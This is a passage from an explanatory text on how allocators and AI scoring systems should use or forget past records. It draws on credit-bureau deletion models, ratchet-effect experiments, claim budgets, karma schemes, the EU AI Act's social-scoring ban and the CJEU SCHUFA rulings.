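An allocator can also help people by forgetting real failures. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) models borrowers who need a new loan every period. Safe borrowers always succeed, while risky borrowers sometimes fail but succeed more often if they make an effort. Lenders cannot see who is risky or who is making an effort, but a credit bureau tells them who has defaulted.

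In the paper's numerical example, each project needs a loan of 1 and returns 3 if it succeeds. A risky borrower's chance of success is 43 percent with effort and about 33 percent without, and the effort costs the borrower 0.15.

1. Ana defaults. Safe borrowers never do, so lenders now know that she is risky.
2. To break even on her next loan, a lender would have to charge 1/0.43, or 2.33, even if she made an effort. She would keep 0.67 if the project succeeded.
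3. Effort raises her chance of success by about 9.7 percentage points. With 0.67 at stake, that is worth 0.065 to her, so she won't spend 0.15 on it.
4. Lenders foresee this and refuse her.
5. If the bureau erases the default, she rejoins borrowers with clean records. Suppose half of them are safe and the risky ones make an effort. Lenders can then charge 1.40, and she keeps 1.60 if she succeeds. Effort is now worth 0.155, slightly more than it costs.

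A clean record also strengthens Ana's incentive by giving her a reputation to lose. But forgetting weakens the incentive for borrowers who have not yet defaulted, because they have less to fear. Elul and Gottardi calculate that if 5 percent of new borrowers are safe, the best policy in this example is to erase each default with a probability of 63.5 percent. An expiry date about nine periods after the default would weaken the incentive by roughly the same amount. Their formula implies that if at least 46 percent are safe, it is best to have no credit bureau.

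The example strongly favours forgetting. A loan to a risky borrower who makes an effort creates 0.14 of value on average, while a loan to one who doesn't loses only 0.0001, so erasing too many defaults does almost no damage.

Deletion helps here because lenders couldn't credibly promise to ignore the record. Each lender would refuse Ana if it could see her default, even though total output is higher when they all lend to her. Elul and Gottardi conclude that regulation has to require deletion. Of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in January 2007, more than 90 percent limited how long bureaus could report negative information.

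### When forgetting does harm

In the same model, keeping the record is sometimes better. If effort cost more than about 0.28 in the example, risky borrowers would not make the effort even to protect their access to credit. Erasing a default would then only lead to funding for another project that loses money on average.

Forgetting also never helps in the model if effort guarantees success, because then only people who didn't try can default. This supports what many people would say on moral grounds, that there is a stronger case for erasing the record of a failed business loan than of a fraud, since the loan may have failed through bad luck. Erasing successes doesn't help either, because it would weaken incentives without giving anyone a fresh start.

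Two of the model's assumptions may not hold in practice. In the model, safe borrowers need no incentive, so charging them more to subsidise risky ones does no harm. If safe borrowers also had to make an effort, the higher charge could discourage them. Lenders in the model also know only what the bureau reports. A real bank knows its own customers' histories, and if other lenders can't see them, it can overcharge the good customers.

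A short record can also encourage people to build a good reputation so they can exploit it. Elul and Gottardi describe a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which players see only a limited stretch of each other's past. They behave well until they reach the best possible reputation, take advantage of it, and then start again.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Deleting default records in Chile reduced total borrowing. Elul and Gottardi cite a study by Bos and Nakamura, which found that total credit rose after a Swedish reform shortened the reporting period. Defaults rose too, and lenders became stricter with people who had poor records.

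### When people hide good performance

People may also have reason to fear a record of doing well. In a tyre factory in the early 1930s, workers paid by the piece pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and the company cut the rate. Afterwards they took care not to earn more than $7. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because the allocator will respond to good performance by demanding more or paying less.

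*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) reproduced this effect in a laboratory. Workers chose an output of 50 or 100 and paid the firm a fee to work there. For a talented worker, producing 100 left 50 points after the cost of effort, and producing 50 left 37.5. The fee was 15 at first, but in the second stage the firm could raise it after seeing the worker's output.

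Talented workers therefore lost 12.5 points in the first stage if they hid their talent. They chose the low output 4 percent of the time when there was only one stage and 61 percent of the time when there were two. They were right to be wary, because firms charged the high fee after 92 percent of high outputs and only 12 percent of low ones.

Competition nearly eliminated the effect. When there were two firms for every worker, no talented worker hid their talent, since they could leave a firm that raised its fee. When there were two workers for every firm, talented workers hid their talent only 12 percent of the time, because they might not be there in the second stage to benefit. A delivery platform that dominates a city is more like the firm without competitors.

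Judging people as a group can also help. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had people do a real task for piece rates, which would fall if they produced too much. Workers held back when the rate depended on their own output, but very little when it depended on the group's, because each preferred to earn as much as possible and let the others hold back. When group members could talk beforehand, they coordinated to hold back again. Holding back early also made workers less productive later, probably because they had less practice.

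This is a rare advantage of an unlinkable allocator. Group totals give people little reason to hide what they can do, although they also give them little reason to contribute, as the results on collective penalties showed.

The ratchet effect may become a bigger problem as allocators get better at learning about individuals. If software works out the lowest pay each rider will accept, riders have a reason to turn down jobs they would otherwise have taken. A platform could prevent this by fixing its rates in advance, or by deleting individual acceptance records before it sets new rates. But if it deleted the records, it could no longer use them to match riders with jobs that suit them.

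### Budgets for claims

An allocator sometimes needs to know how much people want something, and people can lie about that. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for one shift every week. Each week, the shift is worth either 10 or 2 to each of them, with equal chance, and only they know which.

With perfect information, the allocator would give the shift to someone who values it at 10 whenever possible. At least one of them does three-quarters of the time, so the average value would be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If an allocator uses neither memory nor money, people will claim 10 every week if doing so improves their chances. The allocator can therefore do no better than toss a coin, which yields an average of 6, a performance loss of 25 percent.

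A budget discourages exaggeration. Suppose that over two weeks, Ana and Ben must each claim 10 exactly once. If only one of them claims 10 in a given week, that person gets the shift. Otherwise the allocator tosses a coin. If Ana values the first week's shift at 10 and the second at 2, claiming 10 in the second week would use up her one high claim on the shift she values less, so she does best to tell the truth. If she values both shifts equally, she has to misreport one of them.

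When the budget covers more weeks, good and bad weeks even out and people have to lie less often. If each person must claim 10 in exactly half the weeks, the average value is 8 − 4e, where e is the share of claims of 10 that are false.

| Weeks in the budget | False claims of 10 | Average value per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 7.00 |
| 4 | 19% | 7.25 |
| 10 | 12% | 7.51 |
| 40 | 6% | 7.75 |
| 100 | 4% | 7.84 |

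Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a far more general result. Each person reports their preferences on many similar decisions, and must report each preference about as often as it is expected to occur. As the number of decisions grows, the share of lies goes to zero and people get almost what they would if the allocator knew their true preferences. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected one bound in the published paper and confirmed that the theorem holds.

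The allocator has to remember how many claims each person has left, but not how they behaved. A budget gives Ana a reason to report her needs honestly, but because it ignores her behaviour, it gives her no reason to turn up for the shift.

The theorem assumes that the allocator knows how often people have each preference, that one person's preferences reveal nothing about another's, and that everyone announces all their claims at once. Riders who decide week by week may save their claims for too long or run out early. Even if the budget is right on average, about 8 percent of people will have 25 or more important weeks out of 40, at least five more than they can claim. Someone with a chronic illness or a sick child could run short every time. The allocator could give them a larger budget, but it would then need to know why they needed it.

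### Karma

Karma schemes relax some of these assumptions. People bid karma for a resource, the winner pays, and the scheme shares the payment among everyone. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* points out that people acquire karma by letting others go first, so being rich doesn't help. The allocator doesn't have to know how often people have urgent needs. Someone who spends too much early can recover because they keep receiving karma. The scheme can run indefinitely because the total amount of karma stays the same.

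Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the idea with 400 people recruited online. Groups of 20 played 50 rounds, and each person started with 9 karma. Every round, the computer paired people at random and privately told each person how urgently they needed the resource, which went to the higher bidder. In one version, the resource was worth 5 half the time and 1 otherwise. In another, it was worth 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise.

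Random allocation would produce an average value of 3 in either version. Perfect information would raise this to 4 in the first and 4.5 in the second. About 90 percent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively. The gains were smaller than the theory predicts for perfectly rational players, mainly because people bid too much when their need was low. People whose bids were off by up to three or four units on average still did better than under random allocation.

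Random allocation is an easy benchmark to beat because it ignores urgency, but taking turns also ignores urgency and would do no better here. Elokda and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Engelmann and Grimm, in which people had 20 tokens to spend over 40 periods and achieved nearly all the possible gains. That is encouraging for fixed budgets, but the researchers knew exactly how often people would have a high need and set the number of tokens to match.

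Food banks in the United States already use a scheme of this kind. They bid "shares" for donated food, and the system redistributes the day's payments among them every evening. Elokda and colleagues report that participation increased and donations moved more easily. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the rules to several resources at once, and all winners of a resource pay the lowest winning bid.

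A karma balance reveals something about the past, since a low balance suggests that a person has recently won a lot or bid badly. It doesn't reveal misconduct unless the operator deducts karma for missed shifts. An auditor should check for such deductions, because they would turn the balance into a penalty record.

### Rules on which past may count

Another approach is to restrict where an allocator may use a record. The European Union's AI Act does this in Article 5(1)(c), which bans what it calls social scoring. As the law firm Freshfields sets out the conditions, the ban covers an AI system that

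- evaluates or classifies people over time,
- does so on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and
- leads to worse treatment either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or out of proportion to how serious the behaviour was.

Either kind of worse treatment is enough to trigger the ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers companies as well as governments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

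Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, as BusinessWorld reported in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. An AI system that uses unrelated personal characteristics to recommend insurance premiums or assess creditworthiness could count as social scoring, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Credit scoring, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection remain legal if they serve a legitimate purpose, use relevant data with proportionate safeguards and comply with other laws.

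Suppose a delivery platform keeps records of its riders' attendance. If it sold them to a landlord who used AI to choose tenants, the landlord's system would probably be using them in an unrelated context. If the platform used them to assign shifts, the context would be the same, and riders would have to argue that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. That might be true of losing priority for a month because of one day's illness, but probably not of losing it for a week after three unexplained absences.

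The rule fits the moral arguments well because it lets a record deter bad conduct where the conduct occurred, while limiting the power of any organisation that wants to reward obedience in every part of life. But it does not stop five employers from all consulting the same record, since they all use it for hiring. It also sets no time limit, so a lender could use a very old default as long as it was relevant and the treatment was proportionate.

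"Unrelated" will also be hard to apply. A statistician can often find a correlation between, say, late library books and late loan repayments. If a correlation were enough to make two contexts related, the ban would exclude very little. Regulators need to ask instead whether people would have expected their conduct in one context to affect them in the other, which is also what the argument from fair warning requires.

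### How long a credit agency may remember

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that systems outside the ban may still break other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In two judgments on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied the GDPR to SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies credit information to banks and other clients. The court summarises both judgments in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

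In one judgment, on SCHUFA's credit scores, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision about a person if the score plays a determining role in whether clients such as banks grant credit. The GDPR generally prohibits such decisions but allows exceptions, and the court left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid one. A company therefore can't avoid the rule simply by selling scores and leaving the final decision to its clients. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells reliability scores to delivery platforms.

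The other judgment concerned people whom a German court had released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public insolvency register kept this information for six months, but credit agencies kept it for three years under their own code of conduct. The EU court held that private agencies may not keep it longer than the public register does, and that after six months people have the right to have it deleted as soon as possible. It left the German court to decide whether agencies may hold a copy even during those six months.

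The court reasoned that the discharge exists to let people re-enter economic life, and that it is of existential importance to them. German legislators had decided that six months of public access was long enough, and a private archive that lasted six times as long would have defeated their purpose. The court did not ask how long the information helps to predict default. Musto's American study found that old bankruptcies were still informative after ten years, so a purely statistical test might have allowed a much longer period.

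This is a good model for limits on AI allocators because it makes someone accountable to the public choose the expiry date. An operator that chooses its own will usually prefer a longer one, since it benefits from better predictions and doesn't bear the harm to the people it turns away. But the judgment is narrow, because it concerns records of discharged debts and relied on a public register with a deletion date, and no comparable register exists for missed shifts.

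### Comparing the designs

An auditor can adapt the swap test to most of these designs. For an expiry rule, the auditor changes only entries past the expiry date and checks that the decision stays the same. For leniency, the auditor adds a single fault to a clean record. To check a budget, the auditor only needs to count claims, and to check a karma scheme, the auditor confirms that the balances always add up to the same total. Rules on context are harder to check, because an auditor can trace where data came from but still has to judge whether the two contexts are related.

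A platform can also combine designs. It could allocate popular shifts by karma, overlook a single absence, delete absences after 12 weeks and refuse to share them with anyone else.

| Design | Incentive kept | Harm avoided | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Most of it, if detection is good and penalties come soon | Old conduct stops counting | Easy, if the auditor can also find copies and scores derived from old entries |
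| Gradual decay | Similar, with no date to exploit | Old conduct counts for less and less | Harder, because the score can preserve the whole history |
| Overlooking a first fault | Deters repeated misconduct, but not a single offence | Isolated errors and accidents bring no penalty | Moderate, but requires a record long enough to show earlier faults |
| Not using good performance to raise demands | People can safely do their best | Able people do not pay for revealing their ability | Hard, because an operator can give other reasons for raising demands |
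| Fixed budget of claims | Honest claims, but no deterrence of misconduct | No record of conduct | Easy |
| Karma | Honest claims, but no deterrence of misconduct | No record of conduct, and early mistakes are recoverable | Easy, if the operator publishes every reason for a change in balance |
| Rule on context | Full incentive within the original context | A mistake in one part of life does not affect unrelated parts | Hard, because "unrelated" and "disproportionate" require judgement |
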